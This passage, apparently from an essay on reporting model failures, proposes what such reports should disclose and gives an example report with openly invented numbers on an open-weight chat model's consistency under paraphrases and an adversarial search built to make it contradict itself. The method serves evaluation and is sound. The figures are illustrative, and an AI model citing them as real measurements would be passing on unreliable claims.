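Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. A report on consistency also needs both rates, the search budget and the checks on the finds. Here is an example with invented numbers:

> We tested whether an open-weight chat model released in June 2026, less capable than the best current models, believes 400 well-known historical facts. It had answered each of the 400 questions correctly in at least nine of ten tries. We left its reasoning mode on, gave it no tools and asked every question in a new session. To measure the typical rate of inconsistency, we had another model write 20 paraphrases of each question without seeing any answers. The target model's answer conflicted with its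 usual one on 160 of 8,000 paraphrases, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.4% to 2.6%), compared with 0.2% when we repeated the original wording. The conflicts fell on 60 questions, 20 of which had conflicts on four or more paraphrases. We also asked five questions about the consequences of each fact, and 120 of the 2,000 answers, or 6%, conflicted with the fact. To measure the searched rate, we used a guided search designed to make the model contradict itself. It tried 200 rewordings per question and found apparent contradictions on 136 of the 400 questions. Reviewers who had not seen the answers checked that the wordings were equivalent, and we asked both wordings 20 more times. After these checks, contradictions remained on 88 questions, or 22% (95% interval 18% to 26%). A random search with the same budget, proposer, equivalence checker and reviewers found valid contradictions on 40 questions, or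 10%. When we repeated the original wording in place of the rewordings, no contradictions remained after the checks. The model usually gives the same answer to these questions, and its answers to related questions suggest that it believes most of the facts, but a determined user could get it to contradict itself on at least a fifth of the questions. We did not argue with the model, so we don't know whether it would defend these facts under questioning. We also did not examine its internal activity, so we can't say whether it still represents the right answer when it gives a wrong one.
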